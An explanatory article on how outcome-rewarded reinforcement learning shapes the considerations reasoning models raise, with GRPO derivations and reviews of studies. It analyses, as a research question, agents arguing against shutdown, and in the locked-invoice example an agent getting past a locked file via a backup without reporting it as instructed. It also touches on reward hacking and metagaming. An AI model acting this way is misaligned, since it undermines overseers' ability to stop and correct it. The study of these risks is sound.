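# How training on outcomes shapes what reasoning models consider, and whether arguments for continuing become habits

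## What does it mean for training to shape what a model considers?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to many thousands of words. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained these models heavily with reinforcement learning that rewards only the result. This training also makes some considerations appear in the trace more often and others less often. These considerations can include reasons to continue a task, or to stay in operation, when the model could stop. Nobody yet knows how far training turns such reasons into a habit.

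### Where the text of a trace comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces both the trace and the answer. The trace can affect the answer because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input. For example, once the trace contains the line "the file may be in another folder", a search command becomes a likely continuation. When a model works as an agent, it alternates between writing stretches of trace, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. On a long job, this can go on for hours.

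Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* shows the difference with a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model, wrote the poem immediately. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, first wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins, rhyme schemes and clichés to avoid.

The ability to write such paragraphs begins in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of long multiplication, and continuing a story requires a model of what the characters want. When the three Anthropic researchers started a trace for the company's Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret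 goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's aim. They find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this, and think the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining text. An argument against being switched off could have the same source, so finding one in a trace is not, by itself, evidence that reinforcement learning put it there.

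Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, and in it the model learns to imitate chosen examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions of its model along with the finished one. The team used about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, most of them written by other reasoning models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A new model can therefore pick up ways of reasoning from an earlier model that reinforcement learning has already shaped. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, which trained it to favour the better of two responses, before its own reinforcement learning began.

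### Rewarding the result

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result of an attempt and makes the text that led to high scores more likely. Lambert summarizes it as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model towards the correct ones. In one of his examples, the model must add up all prime numbers below 20. A small program extracts the final answer from the response and scores it 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. When the checks are automatic like this, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

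Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the prime-number question and five of them reach 77. The update slightly changes the numbers inside the model, so that the five successful texts become more probable and the other eleven less so. Ettinger and colleagues drop groups in which all the attempts succeed or all fail, because there is nothing to compare. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports that R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, made sixteen attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

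Each attempt is one long text that includes the reasoning trace, and the update formula applies a single score to all of it rather than grading the reasoning separately. If one of the five good attempts contained a pointless detour or a line of self-encouragement, that passage became more probable along with the correct sum. Over many problems, a useless habit that appears equally often in good and bad attempts should gain little, but one that appears more often in good attempts can gain whether or not it contributed anything. As Lambert puts it, the algorithm makes behaviours more likely when they are correlated with correct answers.

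Real training runs don't always reward outcomes alone. R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and a safety grader that read the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning can also affect the reward by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that about 8% of chains of thought had reached the reward function during the training of its Claude Mythos model, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. For mathematics and code, though, the reward usually comes from a checker that looks only at the result.

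R1-Zero's traces still changed during training. They grew longer, and the model checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the company's current models learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

Training may need to change surprisingly little of a model's text to shape what it considers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small pretrained model with a copy that had gone through RLVR. The trained copy wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the original, and solved 19.3% of 120 AIME problems on a single try, against 10%. The researchers then had the original write the responses and substituted the trained copy's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. These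 substitutions recovered roughly nine tenths of the improvement and nearly doubled the length of the responses, since each one changed what the original wrote after it. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not bring the same benefit. In this case, at least, most of the improvement came from which token was chosen at a small number of positions. Competition mathematics is very different from the work agents usually do, so the 4% figure may not apply there.

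### Considerations and continuation arguments

A consideration is a reason, question or option that a model raises in its reasoning trace. For example, an agent repairing a program that has just failed a test might write, "The test may have failed by chance, so I'll run it again. If it fails twice, I'll check the settings file." The agent raises two considerations here, rerunning the test and checking the settings file. In another trace, the same agent might write "the tests only check the output file", which is a consideration about how someone will grade the work. Training shapes what a model considers if it changes how often the model raises such considerations, and in what circumstances.

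A continuation argument is a reason for a model to carry on with a task or stay in operation rather than stop, report that it is blocked, or accept shutdown. Some are ordinary and may be sensible, such as "Only two files are left, so I'll finish before I report back." Others worry safety researchers, such as "If they shut me down now, the job won't get done, so I should prevent that." The definition covers both because each treats what would be lost by stopping as a reason to continue.

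A continuation argument must include a reason for continuing, so a model that only writes "I'll continue" or continues without comment has not made one.

### The locked file

Suppose an agent has to copy 400 invoices from an old archive to a new one. According to its notes, the accounts office will close the month's books from the new archive at six o'clock, and the agent should report any file it cannot open. When it reaches invoice 212, it finds that somebody has locked the file. The operator then writes, "We may stop this run shortly." The agent finds a copy of invoice 212 in a backup folder, uses it, and goes on to invoice 213 without reporting anything.

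It could have come to do so in any of four ways.

1. Reflex action. The trace reads "Access denied on 212. Copying from backup." Training has tied a circumstance, the refusal, directly to a response, and no reason for continuing plays any part.
2. Cached conclusion. The trace reads "I should keep going and get this finished." The model has a stored preference for continuing, which needs no argument. Take away the backup folder and a reflex tied to it has nothing to act on, whereas this preference would set the agent looking for some other route.
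3. Live derivation. The trace reads "The office closes the books at six. If I stop here, 189 invoices will be missing and nobody else is due to copy them. The backup has the same file." The model has worked out from the facts at hand that continuing would serve the goal. It may still have reached the wrong decision, since the notes told it to report the lock.
4. Cached derivation. The trace reads exactly as it does in the live derivation. What training has stored is a tendency to produce this argument when something threatens to end the work, whether or not the facts support it.

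Because the argument happens to be sound on this one run, nobody could tell whether the model worked it out afresh or repeated one it had learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case with the same structure. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, running right and seeking the coin were the same behaviour.

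For the invoice agent, the equivalent of moving the coin is changing the notes. Suppose the agent now reads in them that the office closed its books yesterday and that a second agent is ready to take over wherever this one stops. Stopping then has no downside. A live derivation should disappear, because its premises are false and the agent can read the true ones in the notes, but a cached derivation may remain. The trace might still contain a line about the office being unable to close the month, or the agent might ignore the new facts and replace the old downside of stopping with a new one.

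The practical difference is large. If an agent derives its reasons live, an operator can change its conduct by truthfully telling it that the work is safe or that somebody else will finish it. This is less likely to work if the derivation is cached, and the cached argument may also appear in tasks quite unlike the ones where training rewarded it. A cached derivation would also be harder for a human overseer to judge than a cached conclusion, because it comes with a fluent, relevant-looking argument for letting the agent continue.

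Training could teach a model to reuse arguments for continuing, because on many training tasks an attempt that stops early scores nothing. Reasons for continuing will therefore appear more often in successful attempts, and the update makes those reasons more likely, along with the actions. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thinking as a kind of action that reward can reinforce. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment on models that cheat at coding tasks, suggests that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

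We could also reasonably expect the opposite. An agent whose argument for continuing ignores the facts will sometimes press on when it should have stopped, and if that lowers its reward, training should favour an agent that checks its premises. Much then depends on how often stopping earns the most reward in the training tasks. If it almost never does, the score cannot distinguish an agent that checks its premises from one that merely recites the argument.

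The four-way division is not entirely clean, for two reasons. First, live and cached derivation differ by degree. People keep stock arguments too, and a surgeon who has given the same reasons for operating a hundred times may still be checking them against the patient. Any competent agent probably has some stored readiness to think of what stopping would lose, so the important difference is how strongly the facts control whether the argument appears. Second, OpenAI reports a related difficulty with metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It may be hard to tell whether a model does this for its own sake or as a means to something else.

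The other complication is that the trace may not cause the action. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the reasoning tokens affect a model's final answer, and whether a second model can reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to ensure either. So an agent might write out the whole argument about the accounts office but go to the backup folder by reflex, as it would have without the argument. In that case, the habit of writing the argument would be real but would not affect the decision.

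Whether outcome-based training produces cached derivations is still an open question, and a single trace, however alarming, can't settle it. Researchers would need to compare how the same agent responds to the same locked file under different facts. They would also need to repeat the comparison on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before reinforcement learning began, because the argument may predate that training. Most companies keep such checkpoints private, but Ettinger and colleagues released theirs for every stage of Olmo 3, so outsiders can at least try the comparison on a model of modest size.

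## How does a reward on the final result change the reasoning before it?

When training rewards only the final result, a model should come to raise a consideration in its reasoning more often if doing so improves the average result, and less often if it makes the average result worse. A little calculus gives the size of this effect and shows how a sentence that contributes nothing can become more common along with a useful one.

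### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the policy is the model itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for that text. The average reward is then

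$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

Training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$. Nobody can add up every possible text, so the trainer needs an expression that works from samples. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and substituting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

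$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts that the model writes, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term in the inner sum is the small change to $\theta$ that would make $y_t$ more likely after $y_{<t}$. The same reward multiplies every term in a text's sum.

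With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule would raise the probability of every successful text and make no update for failures, which works but is noisy. To reduce the noise, trainers subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, so that below-average attempts become less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the baseline's contributions average out to zero because the same number multiplies all of them.

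Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same prompt. If the group has $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. The update is

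$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Five of the sixteen attempts at the prime-number question reached 77. The mean reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.48 and each failure about −0.67. Every token in a successful attempt, including filler, gets the same +1.48. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that all tokens in an attempt share the same advantage whenever the reward depends only on the output.

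Real training runs add two restraints. Clipping limits how far training can move the probability of a text or token from its value when the model wrote it. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, pulls the model towards a reference copy. In *DeepSeek-R1* the weight on this penalty was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The next few calculations leave out both clipping and the penalty.

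### The push on one consideration

Suppose that at some point in its trace a model raises a particular consideration with probability $p$. Let $S_1$ be the average reward when it does and $S_0$ the average reward when it does not. The overall average is

$$J=p\,S_1+(1-p)\,S_0$$

A language model computes an unrestricted number for each option and then converts these numbers into probabilities, so it is easiest to measure the push on the log-odds, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. When $z$ rises by a tiny amount, $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. If $S_1$ and $S_0$ themselves stay put, then

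$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(S_1-S_0)$$

The sign depends only on $S_1-S_0$, so training can make a consideration more common even if it is false or irrelevant, as long as attempts go better after the model raises it.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the consideration appears in half of all traces, and falls to about 0.01 when it appears in one in a hundred. Training therefore reinforces rare considerations only weakly, even when they are good, and does not reinforce a consideration that never appears. *SAGE* (2026) found something like this in mathematical solutions. GRPO made already dominant patterns, such as setting out the constraints, substantially more common, while proof by contradiction remained extremely rare. Proof by contradiction became markedly more common only when the researchers added a method that made the model explore less likely branches. The measurement is rough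 because they detected the patterns by keyword and counted only correct solutions.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, the update is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

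where $\bar s_+$ is the average nudge from the successful texts, $\bar s_-$ is the average nudge from the failures, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. For the unanimous groups that the Olmo 3 team drops, $\sigma=0$.

In a large group, the push on a consideration becomes roughly $p(1-p)(S_1-S_0)/\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ doubles the push on a problem that the model solves half the time and multiplies it by about 4.6 on one it solves 5% of the time. At the 5% rate, small groups lose much of this increase because many of them contain no success. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight delivers only 54% of the large-group update at that rate. A popular variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, which removes the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems. This difference in weighting could matter for agents,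 since a block that an agent gets past one time in twenty counts as a very hard problem.

### A blocked agent

Now suppose that an agent meets an obstacle like the locked invoice, but without a convenient backup folder. If its trace contains the thought "there may be another way", it continues with probability 0.9. Otherwise it continues with probability 0.5. Continuing succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1, and failure earns 0. If the agent stops and reports the block, it earns $r$. The average rewards are

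$$S_1=0.9\times0.2+0.1\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_0=0.5\times0.2+0.5\,r$$

and so

$$S_1-S_0=0.08-0.4\,r=0.4\,(0.2-r)$$

| Reward for reporting the block ($r$) | With the thought ($S_1$) | Without it ($S_0$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

If the thought starts out in 30% of traces, the push on its log-odds is 0.21 × 0.08, or about +0.017, when reporting gets no reward, and about −0.008 when reporting gets a reward of 0.3. In a large group, GRPO's division roughly triples both without changing their signs.

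The sign changes at $r=0.2$ because continuing earns an average reward of 0.2. Below that figure, training favours the thought even though continuing fails four times out of five. A developer can reverse this by rewarding honest reports of a block, but only if the reward is greater than 0.2.

The thought raises the chance of continuing by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. If the thought didn't change how often the agent continued, this factor would be zero, and training would not directly make the thought more or less likely. Outcome reward affects a consideration only through what the model does or writes afterwards.

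Agents meet different kinds of block, and the effect of training depends on whether the model distinguishes between them. Suppose reporting always scores 0.3, and 80% of blocks are ordinary faults, where continuing succeeds 60% of the time. The rest are deliberate locks, where continuing always scores 0. The difference $S_1-S_0$ is +0.12 for faults and −0.12 for locks. A model that distinguishes between them will come to think of another way more often at faults and less often at locks. If it treats them alike, the average difference is +0.072, so it will come to think of another way more often at locks too, even though this lowers its score there. A cached derivation could begin this way, as an argument that raises the score on most training tasks and that the model never learns to limit to those tasks.

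### Sentences that come along with a useful thought

Imagine that the agent also sometimes writes "the team is counting on this", and that this sentence has no effect on anything it does next. It follows the useful thought 60% of the time and appears in 10% of traces without that thought. When the useful thought is in 30% of traces, the sentence appears in

$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.1=25\%$$

of them. If training raises the useful thought to 90% of traces, the sentence rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. It has more than doubled without ever helping.

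At the start, with $r=0$, most traces that contain the sentence also contain the useful thought, so a simple tally would make the sentence look useful. Traces with the sentence succeed about 15.8% of the time, and traces without it about 11.3%.

Yet training doesn't push the 60% or the 10% up or down on average. Among traces that already contain the useful thought, the average reward is 0.18 whether or not the sentence follows, so $S_1-S_0=0$ for the sentence. Each attempt that includes the sentence nudges its log-odds by 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and each attempt that leaves it out nudges them by −0.6. These happen 60% and 40% of the time, so the expected nudge is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The same cancellation lets trainers subtract a baseline.

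The cancellation holds only on average. The sentence receives full credit in any one successful attempt, and over a few attempts chance can make it more or less likely to appear. The cancellation also holds only if the sentence has no effect. "The team is counting on this" could easily make an agent a little more likely to press on, in which case training would push the sentence in the same direction as the useful thought. A neural network doesn't store a separate number for each sentence, so an update that strengthens one thought may also strengthen others that resemble it.

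*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masked 13,737 stretches of real mathematical reasoning one at a time and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. In 3.5% of cases, masking the stretch made the right answer more likely. The researchers suggest that giving all tokens equal credit actively reinforces these distractors. That is true within a successful attempt, but over many attempts a distractor has a negative $S_1-S_0$ and should slowly become less common. Giving more credit to the stretches that mattered raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, so equal credit does not seem to have harmed these models much. Mishra and colleagues suspect a different problem, that equal credit favours learning whole templates of reasoning over learning which step matters. If so, that would help explain cached derivations, but their experiments measured the updates during training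 and not the habits of the finished model.

Random rewards are a harder test of the cancellation argument. If a coin toss decides the reward, $S_1-S_0$ is zero for every consideration, so on average nothing should change. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable graders, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

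Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the model's scores. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a training update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this asymmetry could amplify whatever the model already tends to write, which for this model included a helpful habit of reasoning in code. It also reports a challenge from researchers who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and could do harm. Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved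 little or got worse.

The episode means that a trace can change during training for reasons unrelated to reward, though it gives no good reason to abandon the formula. An experimenter who sees arguments for continuing become more common should check whether the same happens under random rewards. DeepSeek used a much looser clipping limit for R1, 10 instead of 0.2, so this distortion was probably small there.

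### Choosing among existing patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether real training works by this kind of selection. They divide a response into a question $q$, a reasoning pattern $r$ that the model selects, and an answer $a$ that it reaches by following the pattern. (This $r$ is not the reward for reporting a block.) Reinforcement learning could improve the choice of pattern, the success rate of each pattern, or both.

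The experiments used three kinds of task. In Easy Countdown, the model must reach a target by adding and subtracting given numbers, for example making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. In Long Arithmetic, it works through a long expression full of parentheses. Difficult Math consists of many variants of a few competition-style problems, such as finding how many whole-number lengths the third side of a triangle can have. Responses were grouped by their pattern of reasoning. For Long Arithmetic, the pattern was defined by the number of lines of working. For the other two tasks, DeepSeek V3 sorted responses into patterns such as "start with the largest numbers and adjust". The models studied were small, with half a billion parameters for the first two tasks and seven billion for the third.

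To measure how often a pattern succeeds separately from how often it appears, the researchers took the beginnings of responses written by the model before reinforcement learning. They had both that model and the trained one continue from these beginnings, and counted how often each model reached the right answer.

Training greatly changed how often each reasoning pattern appeared. On Countdown, the untrained model mainly used three patterns, and training moved it away from its weakest pattern and towards its most successful. On the triangle problem, only the most successful pattern became much more common. The success rates of individual patterns often, but not always, stayed about the same, most clearly on Countdown. Chen and colleagues qualify this result with "sometimes".

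Their theory then assumes that the success rates never change. In that case, and without the KL penalty, the gradient on a pattern's parameter is the pattern's probability times its success rate minus the model's average accuracy, or $p(1-p)(S_1-S_0)$ when the only two patterns are "raises the consideration" and "does not".

With more than two patterns, a common and decent one can slow the growth of a rare and excellent one. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the best pattern starts at 5% of responses, the second best at 70% and the rest at 25%. If their success rates are 90%, 60% and 10%, average accuracy is 49%. The push on the best pattern is then 0.05 × 0.41, or about 0.02, and on the second best 0.70 × 0.11, or about 0.08, so training at first strengthens the second best more. The best pattern eventually becomes dominant, but Chen and colleagues prove that this can take extremely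 long when it starts out rare. For an agent, the common and decent pattern might be "try the command again", and the rare and better one "ask the operator what the lock is for".

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can shorten the delay, because it sets how often each reasoning pattern appears at the start. This includes unwanted patterns. If the example traces often contain arguments for pressing on, reinforcement learning starts with more of these arguments that it can reinforce.

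Chen and colleagues also calculate where training would end if it ran long enough with the KL penalty in place. For two patterns, their result amounts to

$$z_{\text{final}}=z_{\text{start}}+\frac{S_1-S_0}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. With $\beta=0.04$, the blocked agent's difference of 0.08 adds 2 to the log-odds, which takes the useful thought from 30% to 76% of traces. With DeepSeek's 0.001 it adds 80, which is certainty for all practical purposes. Even a difference of 0.005 would take the thought from 30% to 98%. This leaves out GRPO's division, and runs usually stop well short of the end point, but a weak penalty clearly offers little protection against a small, consistent advantage. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves for GRPO itself that repeated updates settle at a success rate above that of the reference model.

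Training seems to narrow a model's reasoning to a few patterns rather than just one. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped recurring phrases in solutions to 50 training problems and found that RLVR compressed the reasoning into a small set of rigid structures.

Chen and colleagues' evidence is good for the tasks they chose but limited beyond them. They sorted responses with a language model, which gives coarse categories, and several of their tasks are variants of one problem. They found a similar shift between Qwen-2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, on one question from each of four tasks, but could not measure QwQ's success rate for each pattern. They also trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates its baseline differently, but both methods make a consideration more or less likely in basically the same way.

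### Can reward build a new procedure?

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a very simple model to reason in steps, under a condition on the training data. In that setting, reinforcement learning does more than choose among ready-made patterns.

The task gives the model a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate chains, and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with a fixed number of layers cannot always do this in a single step, but it can if it writes down points along the way. The reward depends only on which end the model reaches, so a model that wanders about its chain for a long time, mostly stepping backwards, can earn almost full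 reward, as can one that follows the arrows directly.

The model begins with a slight preference for stepping forwards rather than backwards. If a fixed share of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to step forwards every time with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a training time that grows only polynomially with the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with that length.

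The difference $S_1-S_0$ explains why. Far from the end, an untrained model will almost certainly make a random jump before it arrives, and after a jump either end is equally likely. One forward step at the start therefore barely affects the result, while the same step near the end affects it a lot. Because the model uses the same internal numbers at every point in the chain, what it learns on short journeys also works on long ones.

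Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They tested it on problems at complexity level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

In the last case, the model had never trained on anything as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems failed as well. On a version of the task with a single chain of variables, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the target and then calculated forwards.

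Training did more than select among finished patterns, since the success rate of the whole procedure rose along with its frequency, but it still strengthened a tendency that was already present. The proof covers a one-layer model on an artificial task, and the experiment with the larger model covers one type of mathematics problem, so we can't tell from either how often large training runs build procedures that are new to the model.

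### Mathematics contains no shutdown

R1-Zero trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems. In a mathematics episode, no one threatens to end the run or asks the model to stop, so whether the model would argue against shutdown doesn't affect its reward. Outcome training on such problems therefore doesn't directly encourage or discourage that argument.

A model can give up on a mathematics problem during training, but it then gets a reward of $r=0$, so another attempt is better if it has any chance of success. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts such as "let me try a different approach" across a very large number of problems. In mathematics, this habit is harmless and usually helpful.

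If mathematics training does make a model more likely to argue for staying in operation, it must do so by generalization, through whatever internal numbers are shared between getting stuck on an equation and being told to stop. Ran-Milo and colleagues demonstrate generalization from short chains to long ones, where the same procedure is correct in both. An operator's stop message is a very different situation from an unsolved equation, and trying again may be the wrong response to it. The formula can't be used to estimate how far the habit would carry over, so researchers have to measure it.

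## Which reasoning strategies become more frequent?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning most visibly encourages models to check earlier work and try again. DeepSeek gave the first well-known evidence of this in January 2025. For *DeepSeek-R1*, three people listed ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them in the traces of its model R1-Zero. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stops partway through an equation, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts again from the first line.

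These counts are weaker evidence than they look because R1-Zero's responses were also getting longer. Longer texts contain more of most words, especially "but" and "however", which were also counted. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so the spike in "wait" may be partly due to the higher limit. Reinforcement learning may not have introduced reflection either, since *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites researchers who found self-reflection as early as epoch 0, before this training could have had an effect.

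### Why one model learned and another did not

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test. It used the full version of Countdown, which also allows multiplication and division. For example, one can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started with low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy. Llama reached only about 30%.

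The researchers then used another language model to look for four behaviours in the responses: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate target) and backward chaining (working back from the goal to the numbers needed). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

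Qwen might simply have been better at arithmetic, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown examples, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets, one with all four behaviours and four built around backtracking. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had traces filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the four-behaviour examples. Another set showed all four behaviours, but every solution was wrong.

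| Llama's priming | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four behaviours, wrong solutions only | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty trace or placeholders | About 30–35% |

The strategies in the examples are the most likely cause of Llama's improvement. Examples with wrong solutions helped no less than those with correct ones, which suggests that Llama wasn't simply learning correct solutions. Placeholders didn't help, so more room to compute doesn't explain the improvement either. But a wrong attempt at Countdown can still contain much sound arithmetic, so the experiment rules out correct answers as the cause more firmly than correct steps.

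In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming set paired them with backtracking alone, so whether a strategy persists seems to depend partly on which others compete with it. Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until one worked. It kept checking after it stopped writing such remarks, and a model could in principle continue by reflex after it stops writing out an argument for continuing.

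Because priming with Countdown examples might have taught Llama only about Countdown, the researchers also trained it further on general mathematical web pages, rewritten as questions with worked reasoning. Llama went on to match Qwen when these pages were rich in the four behaviours, but improved little when they contained few of them.

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) repeats the comparison with agents that search the web. The four behaviours it studies are checking facts across sources, judging which sources to trust, changing the search plan and recovering from errors. A small model was primed on traces that showed all four, then trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 23.6 when the traces ended in correct answers and 23.5 when they ended in wrong ones. Without priming, it scored 13.9 after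 reinforcement learning.

Developers often filter fine-tuning examples by outcome, but these results suggest that a model might learn to argue for continuing even from a trace in which an agent makes that argument and then fails.

### Creating strategies or selecting them

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. Other researchers think it can create new ones. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training creates new strategies, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even in thousands of attempts.

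Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found mostly the reverse. They compared seven trained models with their originals, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. All seven lost more correct solutions than they gained, though some only slightly more. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with an unusually long training run, 2,388 correct solutions were within reach both before and after training, 175 only before, and 48 only after. On AIME 2024, the original solved 93.3% of the problems at least once in 8,192 attempts, and a ProRL model solved 83.3%. But ProRL's original had already learned from DeepSeek R1's traces, so any strategy that reinforcement learning had created in R1 could count here as one the model already had.

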